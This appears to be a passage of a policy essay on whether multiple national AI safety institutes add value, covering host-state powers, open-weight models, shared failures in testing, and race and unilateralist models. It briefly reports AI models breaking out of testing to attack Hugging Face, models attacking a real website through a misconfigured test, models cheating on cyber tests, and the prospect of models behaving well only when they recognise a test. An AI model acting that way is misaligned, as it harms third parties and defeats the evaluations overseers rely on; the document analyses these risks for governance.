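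| Task | Closest rule | Reason | What one more country adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and discovery of hazards | Best-shot | One good result helps everyone if its finder shares it | Another chance of a discovery |
| Protection of model weights | Weakest-link, among the places that hold them | A thief has to succeed only once | Nothing, or one more place to defend |
| Stopping a dangerous training run | Unequal weights, almost all on the host state | Only the host state can give binding orders on the site | Evidence and persuasion |
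| Coordinated halt | Weakest-link or threshold, among countries that can reach the frontier | One capable country that continues can defeat the purpose | A great deal if it is the last capable country outside |
| Incident reporting | Sum, with a threshold for rare patterns | Countries see different incidents | A steady gain if reports are comparable |
| Defence against misuse | Sum for local harm, weakest-link for harm that spreads | Each country protects its own people and systems | Protection at home, and sometimes abroad |

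Discovery depends more on how good the best institute is than on how many there are. A reliable way to detect deception in a model would be as useful to thirty countries as to one, and thirty mediocre institutes might never find it. More institutes raise the chance that one succeeds, especially if they try different methods, but each adds less than the one before. Hirshleifer's theory predicts the worst free riding on this kind of task, so governments will probably underfund it. A small country may do more good by specialising in one hazard than by founding a general institute.

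Protecting model weights currently concerns very few countries, though it looks like a task for all of them. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of leading American models stay in the United States while customers around the world use the models through cloud services. The weakest link is therefore most likely an American company or data centre. Giving a foreign institute its own copy of the weights for more thorough testing would create another target for thieves.

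A coordinated halt needs all or nearly all of the countries that can build frontier models, but no others. A halt agreed by a hundred other countries would achieve very little without the United States and China. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American companies to pace their development. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that both Washington and Beijing rejected the idea, and that the state newspaper China Daily called it a self-serving bid for profit. The two governments did plan to begin a dialogue on AI safety in November.

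Reporting and local defence gain the most from wide participation. If investigators need three similar incidents to recognise a new kind of attack, and three countries have each seen one, none will recognise it without the others' reports. Developers of closed models can watch how customers use their systems, so they hold much of this information and their reports matter more than those of most governments. How far one country's defence affects others depends on the harm. Securing hospitals against cyberattack mainly helps the country that does it, but everyone is in danger if one country fails to contain an engineered virus.

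### What only the host state can reach

A frontier model can do harm before its developer sells it to anyone. *Locked Down* (Leicht, 2026) describes how OpenAI's leading internal model, without instruction, broke out of testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other governments can control their own markets, but that has little effect on a model that is not yet for sale, so only the host state can intervene during training and internal use.

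In June 2026 the US government used part of this power. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

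The letter followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials considered the result a potential cyber weapon, while Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days, having agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The effect soon reached OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

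The episode is strong evidence that a host state can remove a model from the whole world market, but weaker evidence that it can stop training. The order covered foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American staff could continue to use and develop the models. The order's legal basis is also uncertain because, as Rozenshtein explains, export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely. An order to stop a training run inside the United States would probably need a different legal basis.

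The host state may also control what other countries' institutes can see. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare that October, Conner (2026) described the American arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published its framework, and Conner listed as an open question whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute and others like it could test new American models before release only with the US government's permission.

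A task that only one government can perform has no backup if that government performs it badly. The Atlantic Council criticises the June decision for relying on criteria the public has never seen. No other government could have issued or lifted the order. Other countries can still improve the host state's decisions by finding dangers it has missed. Suppose a foreign institute has a 40% chance of finding such a danger, and the host state would act on the warning half the time. Neither would remove any of this risk alone, but together they would remove 20% of it, so their effects are superadditive in this case.

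### Models that anyone can copy

Open-weight models are hard to sort this way because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model after release, and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards. The developer also can no longer see how people use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with a case in which Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees.

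Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) cites a July 2026 AISI estimate that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. This short lead limits what American companies could achieve by halting alone. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, they would match the halted models' cyber capabilities in about four to seven months, though they might slow down if they had been learning from the American models.

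Before a model's weights are released, the host state has the decisive power over their release. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets a Chinese proposal for new export controls as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, even if it has no current plan to do so. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control in a July speech, and judges that the government has not yet decided how to balance them. But a Chinese ban would not be enough if another country allowed the release of an equally capable model. Restraint over open weights is therefore a weakest-link task for the countries that could build such a model.

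Restricting the release of open-weight models is unusually difficult because governments and companies disagree about whether release does more harm than good. The Trivium China Podcast describes open models as part of China's geopolitical position, with roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face now built on Chinese ones. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need capable models too. CBS News reports, for example, that when Hugging Face staff investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on closed models blocked some of their work, so they turned to open-weight models.

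Once a developer has published the weights, a national ban can do much less. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press defends such bans, since a safety review means little if a model that fails it stays available. It also quotes the standard objection that a US ban would bind legitimate American users while bad actors abroad simply downloaded the model. Khawam (2026) takes a middle position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that controls can still work at certain chokepoints.

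Once an open-weight model is released, protection depends mostly on defenders in each country, including countries without a frontier developer. This is probably the best argument for having capable institutions in many places. If one institute finds a dangerous ability in a closed model and warns other countries, they may have several months to repair their systems before anyone with enough computing power can get the same ability from an open-weight model. The warning will do little good in a country without people to make the repairs.

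## Similar mandates and shared failures

An extra institution does little good if it makes the same mistakes as the others. When one fault defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. National AI institutes are prone to such failures because many have similar mandates, test the same few models with similar tools, and get much of their information from the same companies.

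### How backups fail together

Redundancy means having a backup that can do the job when something fails. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of aviation safety, Downer (2009) explains that engineers rely heavily on redundancy because the failure probabilities of independent parts multiply. This lets engineers calculate a level of reliability that they could hardly demonstrate by testing.

The calculation is wrong if the part and its backup share a weakness. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. The identical backup shut down within milliseconds of it, and the rocket broke up. People can also introduce a shared weakness. Several engines failed on a Lockheed L-1011 airliner because the same staff had serviced all three and left the same seals out of each.

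In experiments Downer cites, backups designed differently from the original were safer than identical ones, but they still failed together more often than independent ones would. Designers with similar training tend to solve a problem in similar ways, and even very different designs can perform poorly in the same unusual conditions. Two AI institutes that hire from the same research community will probably share some blind spots, even if their staff never communicate.

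### A floor that more institutions cannot lower

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate the effect of a shared cause. Let q be the probability that one body misses a dangerous model, and β the fraction of its misses that come from a cause common to all the bodies. The probability that all n bodies miss the model is approximately

βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared miss, and the second is the chance that all the bodies miss the model for separate reasons.

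Suppose that three bodies each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If instead a quarter of each body's misses have a cause common to all three, that cause makes them all miss it 5% of the time. Separate causes add about 0.3% (0.15³), so all three miss it about 5.3% of the time.

| Number of bodies | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 25% |
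|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

Adding more bodies never brings the result below 5%, but halving β to 12.5% lowers it to about 3.0% with only three bodies. A government would do better to make the three existing institutes less alike than to found a fourth.

The model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail at once, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a reliability software manual. A real cause might disable only two of three, and engineers have more detailed models for such cases. Estimating β is also difficult. The nuclear industry has studied common-cause failures since the 1970s, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still considers its methods uncertain. NRC analysts group components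 with, for example, the same manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and the agency cautions that its current methods may overestimate the danger in some cases. AI institutes have no comparable record of failures, so the 25% here is only an illustration.

### One faulty test, four developers

The misconfigured tests that Anthropic reported in 2026 turned out to be part of a common-cause failure. They came from Irregular, an Israeli startup with roughly 45 employees. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes it as one of several startups that test new models for the large developers. One of its scenarios asked a model to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the test environment had internet access by mistake, and that the startup's engineers had not noticed the fictional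 company's name matched a real web domain. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site.

The fault affected tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, but the public learned of it in separate announcements over the next seven weeks. Constantin concludes that what had looked like several breakouts was largely one problem at one supplier. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, told The Record, however, that a shared root cause does not make the events a single incident. Both can be right, since each attack had its own consequences. But the four companies did not have four independent chances of noticing the fault, even though each had its own security staff.

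News of one failure helped expose another. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, report that Anthropic discovered some breaches from April only in July, when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Sharing reports of failures can therefore reduce the damage from common-cause failures, even though sharing test environments makes them more likely.

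At least one government has used the same supplier. PublicTechnology reported in 2024 that the British institute had awarded Pattern Labs a contract worth almost £460,000 to develop attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Pattern Labs later changed its name to Irregular, as the company's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* confirms. There is no sign that the faulty scenario reached the institute. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the institute's own July incident was separate. Still, a government that wants an independent check on a developer's testing should find out who supplied each.

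### When extra guards reduce security

A shared cause of failure can make an additional safeguard useless. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that one can even do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

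Any guard added to a force might be working for the attackers, and one such insider could defeat the whole force. Sagan called this problem common-mode error. It is a realistic worry, since Bunn and Sagan found in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Aircraft engines have a similar problem. In an example from Downer, each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on one engine. The chance of disaster is then 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two and 3.9% with four. Beyond two engines, the added risk of an explosion outweighs the benefit of another backup.

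Another danger is shirking. Guards and agencies, unlike engines, may take less care when they know they have a backup. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects they missed the error partly because there were so many of them, though the crash alone cannot prove this.

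The last is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Managers at the company that made its rocket boosters first wanted to postpone the launch because cold weather might weaken a rubber seal. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold weakened both seals.

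Having several national institutes test AI models could add risk in three ways. Each institute with deep access to unreleased models is another place where secrets can leak or a test can go wrong. An institute may test a model less carefully if it knows that the British institute has already examined it. A developer may also release a model sooner because several governments have looked at it.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004) accepted that extra guards can get in one another's way, and added other problems, such as tired staff and rushed background checks. But he denied that these problems settle whether to hire more guards. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so a larger force might make each of them more willing to fight. A larger force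 can also require two people for critical tasks. A single traitor could be disastrous in a force of five but probably not in a force of twenty.

Bunn also showed that the result depends heavily on how strong these effects are assumed to be. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Security peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, security peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there as far as Bunn's graph extends. No public data existed to choose between these curves, so Bunn recommended collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged.

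*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation where managers hire guards until security reaches a target. Only common-mode error made the policy backfire by itself. Security rose at first, then fell as managers hired more guards than they could supervise and more infiltrators got in. Shirking made the infiltration problem worse, but by itself it wasted money without stopping security from reaching the target. Overcompensation by itself did not reduce security either, but it led managers to take on more risky facilities, which left less margin if infiltrators appeared.

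These results partly reflect the model's assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, however many colleagues the guard has, so shirking in the model could not have caused the collapse that follows from Sagan's numbers. The most useful result for AI policy is that security stayed close to the target when supervision grew along with the number of guards. A network that gives more institutes access to sensitive AI models would also need to expand its vetting and security.

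### One set of rules for banks

International bank regulation is a larger test of what happens when many authorities adopt the same approach. The Basel Accords are common standards for bank capital, the money from owners that absorbs a bank's losses. Romano (2019) argues in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* that these standards spread one mistake around the world before the 2008 financial crisis.

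The Basel rules gave banks in many countries the same incentive to hold securities backed by bundles of loans, including American mortgages. Many banks funded these purchases with asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. In January 2007 commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of this debt in US dollars, and non-American banks accounted for $412 billion of it. When American borrowers began to default, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad mortgages and stopped renewing their loans. Romano thinks that more varied rules would have led banks to make more varied investments, so fewer would have been in trouble at once. She adds that common rules are slow to correct because many countries must agree to each change.

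The best reply is that the crisis began largely outside the Basel rules. By Romano's own account, it started in shadow banking, where institutions borrow and lend much as banks do but without banking regulation. Shadow banking's gross liabilities reached about $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with $14 trillion for traditional banks. Banks also bundled and sold loans partly to avoid capital requirements. On this reading, the common rules covered too little, and separate national rules would have given banks even more gaps to exploit. Different rules also would not have kept the panic out of a country, because investors fled even from assets that had shown no sign of trouble, such as car loans.

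Romano has good evidence that common rules encouraged banks to hold the same assets, but much weaker evidence that national variety would have prevented the crisis, since nobody can observe how the alternative rules would have worked. She concedes that variety would not eliminate crises, and she does not want to abandon cooperation. Regulators can supervise international banks together without having identical rules. *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, an earlier article by Romano, proposes letting countries depart from Basel if other regulators review and approve the change. Those regulators would then monitor its effects and withdraw permission if it increased the risk to the whole system.

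AI governance could repeat the Basel problem if many countries accepted the same test as proof of safety. Developers would then have a reason to train their models to pass that test, and any danger it failed to measure would go unnoticed in all those countries. The reply to Romano applies too, because developers could move their riskiest work to wherever the test was not required. A common minimum with room for stricter or different national tests would deal with both problems better than full uniformity or no uniformity.

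### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, new control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Other countries' regulators had largely relied on the American certification, which is normal in aviation, so one flawed approval put the aircraft into service around the world.

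The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that neither independence nor mutual reliance is always better. Dozens of national authorities had the legal power to reject the aircraft, but that power gave little protection while they relied on the same evidence. No major regulator grounded it after the first crash. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected the fault, but the public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing a year later.

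After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, national regulators stopped acting together. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The European regulator did so in January 2021 after its own review, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in 2023. Having separate regulators therefore helped more after there was public evidence of danger than it had during certification. It let other countries protect their passengers without waiting for the FAA, and probably made it harder for the FAA to delay grounding the aircraft.

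Repeating the whole certification in every country would be very expensive, and few countries have enough specialists. Regulators could instead accept another country's work on familiar parts and examine new safety-critical ones themselves. However, regulators can reach different conclusions even with identically worded rules. Downer describes how European authorities interpreted a rule on separating backup wiring in the Boeing 747-400 more strictly than the FAA did. Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process, and there are now two versions of the aircraft, one of which may be safer because the regulators judged independently.

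### What AI institutes share

AI institutes depend on developers much as aviation regulators depended on Boeing and the FAA. The British and American institutes both work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in the companies' models. Whittaker explains in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that this work is voluntary and uses access that the developers provide. If a developer gives both institutes an early version of a model and later changes it, neither will have tested the version the public uses.

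Common software and methods also link the institutes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), best-practice guidance from the international network of institutes, points evaluators to two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot, which include many public tests. A bug in a popular package, or a flaw in one of its tests, could affect results in many countries.

A method can also be wrong without any bug. Evaluators normally limit how much computing a model may use on a task by capping the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, it can process. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that evaluators need high token limits to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that leading models could complete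 appeared to double every 40 to 50 days, instead of every 67 to 91. If ten institutes had adopted the lower limit as a standard, all ten would have underestimated the models, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

The tested model can be a shared cause of failure. In one analysis, AISI found that every model tried to cheat on some cyber tests. A model that can recognise a test could be more troubling, because it might behave well in every institute's tests and differently in ordinary use. Adding more institutes would not help if their tests were similar enough for the model to recognise them all.

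If every institute has a mandate to concentrate on cyberattacks and biological weapons, all of them may miss a danger outside those fields. In the beta-factor model, β is then 100% for that danger, so ten institutes are no more likely to catch it than one.

### Comparability and independence

Using different sources of information gives engineers a stronger form of variety than building the same thing in different ways. Downer notes that aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. For AI, one institute could test models with the developer's help, another could examine them without it, and a third could study incidents after release. These differences are more useful than minor variations on one set of questions.

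Differences in national expertise can also be useful. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which institutes from several countries tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. An institute that worked only in English could easily miss a safeguard that fails in Japanese or Swahili. It also helps if institutes use different suppliers and computing limits, and keep some test questions secret so that developers cannot train their models to answer them. But differences in terminology or in the format of results offer little protection and make mistakes harder to find.

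Institutes do need some comparability. If two of them test a model in different ways and disagree, they must know enough about each other's methods to work out why. Common methods may also make a weak institute much better. Suppose three institutes adopt a common method that cuts each one's miss rate from 20% to 12% but raises the shared fraction of misses from 25% to 50%. The chance that all three miss a dangerous model rises from 5.3% to 6.0%, although each is much better individually. If the common method instead cuts each miss rate to 8%, that chance falls to 4.0% and the loss of independence is worth accepting. The case for common methods is therefore strongest where institutes are new and inexperienced, and weaker where they are already competent.

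Institutes can get much of the benefit of comparability by reporting their results in a common way, even if their tests differ. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. Institutes could all run a small set of common tests to check their basic competence, then spend most of their effort on tests of their own.

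In 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. A joint assessment saves effort and lets the institutes pool their expertise, but if they agree on a method at the start, they get only one answer when they might have had two. They could instead test a model separately, record their conclusions and only then compare them, so that they can recheck any points on which they disagree.

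## How one country's rules change what others do

When a national rule restricts companies, foreign firms may take over the restricted business, and other governments may copy the rule or relax their own in response. These reactions can make an institution's benefit to the world much larger or smaller than its direct effect at home suggests.

### Relocation and the race to the bottom

A strict rule becomes less effective when companies relocate to avoid it. A race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract or keep business, can also undo existing rules.

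Environmental policy gives more evidence of relocation than of a race to the bottom. The economists Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that American net imports from Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986 grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most, so some polluting production probably moved. Yet rich countries' environmental laws mostly became stricter from the 1970s onwards. Pollution control is a small part of most firms' costs, so governments had less to fear from strict rules than the race-to-the-bottom theory suggests.

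The evidence on labour standards is less reassuring. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati compared 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. A race to the bottom in AI might therefore be hard to see in legislation, because a government could keep its testing law but give its inspectors less money or access.

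With frontier AI, governments also fear that a rival will get a powerful technology first, which is rarely a concern with factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. That argument can weaken a rule even if no company moves abroad.

### Why racing teams take risks

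In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this fear as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

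A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival builds one, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. A slight cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which happens one time in n, so each team has less reason to be careful when there are more teams.

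The table's values come from the model's formulas with enmity set to 0.5. Cutting precautions can easily decide the race when μ is small, but capability matters much more when μ is large.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
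| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams gamble, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

The teams in this model build AI, so a national programme to build a domestic frontier model adds a team, but a new testing institute in a country without a frontier developer does not. A government that owns shares in a developer may have its own reason to want that developer to win.

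The model also suggests a reason for a network to be careful about what it publishes. When institutes rank AI models by capability, every team learns where it stands. With two teams and μ = 5, moving from private to public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk from 3% to about 10%, although with μ = 1 it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust. Institutes could avoid part of this problem by sharing information about dangers and remedies without ranking developers.

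The model assumes that teams calculate perfectly, but some evidence suggests that real people also gamble when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game of at least five rounds in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A rule that leaves one country behind could therefore make its government less cautious later.

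### Restraint by one country or one company

A rule can make a country's own AI safer but raise the risk for the world. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it, during the period when AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. If both race, the global probability of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader caps its monthly risk, the risk from its own AI falls from 75% to 65%, but global risk rises to 97%. If it instead requires its developers to do research with older models, the risk from its own AI falls to 68% and global risk rises to 87%.

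Both rules backfire because they slow the leader late, when its models are most dangerous, giving the unrestrained follower time to catch up. A rule that instead limits research throughout and moves more computing power into safety lowers global risk to 41%. The timing of a rule can therefore matter more than its strictness. These figures describe a scenario, since Gan took the 75% from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

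In the same scenario, the leader could lower global risk to 29% by pausing alone for 12 months while continuing safety research. If both countries paused for 12 months, the risk would be only slightly lower, at 27%. But a joint pause can last longer. The follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months, whereas a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. This assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes. If the follower still goes on to finish on its own, the risk after the 24-month joint pause is 79%.

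Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a similar model for competing companies. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If one of three companies cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs only partly, from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The one company's cut achieves 27% of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

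Because the three companies are identical, their separate reductions add up to 81% of the reduction from the common limit. The common limit therefore achieves about 1.2 times the sum of the separate reductions, so the effect is modestly superadditive.

In this model, safety requirements reduce risk less if they don't also limit speed. If every company must raise the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, each responds by racing faster, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same share used for safety and a coordinated limit on research, the risk falls to about 4%.

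### Any country may permit, or any country may block

Even governments that want only the common good can produce a bad result if each is free to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead. The most optimistic country therefore decides the outcome, and the more countries there are, the more likely its estimate is to be wrong.

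Suppose each of ten countries can release the same dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty countries, the chance is about 64%.

The opposite rule lets any country block a release. A dangerous model then gets out only if all ten countries wrongly approve it. But if each country wrongly rejects a safe model 5% of the time, together they block 40% of safe models. A majority rule avoids most errors of both kinds.

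| Rule for ten countries | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may permit | 40% | Almost zero |
| At least six must approve | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| Any one may block | Almost zero | 40% |

The very small probabilities assume that the countries' errors are independent. If a quarter of the errors have a cause common to all ten countries, the chance of releasing a dangerous model is at least 1.25% under every rule.

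The two kinds of error also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Nobody can recall published model weights, whereas a government can reconsider a blocked model. This favours a power to block models that could cause a catastrophe. But a veto that also covered ordinary models would delay useful medicine, software and tools for defenders. Countries can also use vetoes for other purposes. Bostrom and colleagues point to the early UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union repeatedly blocked membership applications.

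The release of open-weight models currently follows something close to the permit rule, since any country able to build one can allow its release. In the ten-country example, making one country infallible lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points, while making all ten infallible lowers it by 40 points, about 1.3 times the sum of the ten individual reductions. Under the block rule, the countries act as repeated checks on one model, so their combined effect is less than the sum of their separate effects.

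Countries can reduce the problem without a formal vote. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that countries first share their evidence and reasoning. If they still disagree, each should demand stronger evidence than it would if it alone could act. In one of their examples, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but if there are four agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

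### How strict rules spread

Strict rules can also spread without any agreement. The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which carmakers adapted to California's strict emission standards and other states later adopted similar ones. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European Union rules the "Brussels effect".

A company selling in a large market with strict rules must comply or leave. If making separate versions is expensive, it will probably sell the compliant version everywhere. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data protection law to its customers worldwide. A company that has already paid to comply may also support the same rule in its home country, where it would burden competitors that have not yet done so.

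But AI companies can often keep markets separate. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU new models that handle both images and text, citing regulatory uncertainty, while releasing them elsewhere. But in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide because it could not apply the American order to foreign nationals alone. A rule is therefore most likely to spread if it changes the model itself, for example by requiring developers to remove a dangerous ability during training. A rule about labels or user settings is easier to confine to one country.

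Rules do not spread this way to models that developers keep for internal or military use. Governments can strengthen the effect by making market access conditional on foreign safeguards, but doing so already requires them to choose a common condition.

### How one adoption makes the next worthwhile

One country's safeguards can raise the value of another's. Brookings' *Interdependent Security Implications for Homeland Security Policy and Other Areas* illustrates this with airlines. Screening luggage is expensive, and an airline that screens its own passengers' bags may still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Knowing that other airlines do not screen may be enough to dissuade it from screening.

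Suppose an attack would cost an airline 100 units, with a 20% chance of a bomb in its own passengers' luggage and a separate 40% chance of one in a bag transferred from another airline. If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves the first airline an expected 20 units. If the other airline does not, screening saves only 12, because 40% of the time a transferred bomb would destroy the aircraft anyway. If screening costs 15 units, each airline will screen if the other does, but neither will start alone. Both screening and neither screening are therefore stable outcomes, even though both airlines are better off when both screen.

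The economists Heal and Kunreuther show in *Social Reinforcement* that when people's actions reinforce one another in this way, a group can sometimes tip everyone from a bad stable outcome to a better one. In *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), they apply the idea to countries and call such a group a tipping set.

For example, suppose that five countries can each adopt a safeguard that costs 7 units. It is worth 4 units to a country acting alone, plus 2 more for every other country that has adopted it. No country would adopt it alone, and a second adopter would gain only 6. But two countries that commit together are a tipping set, because the safeguard is then worth 8 to a third, which joins, and the other two follow. If three of the five later withdrew, the safeguard would be worth only 6 to each of the remaining two, and they would withdraw as well.

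Adoption of a rule can tip from a few countries to many only if each country that adopts it makes adopting more attractive to the next. This could hold for securing model weights, if several countries have copies. Testing is different because a country may rely on results that another has already shared instead of running its own tests.

### Weak rules in a chain of developers

A company may also do less to make its product safe if others must meet a safety standard. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this among firms, not countries, in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. One firm builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can pay to make the product safer, safer products earn more, and the two share the revenue.

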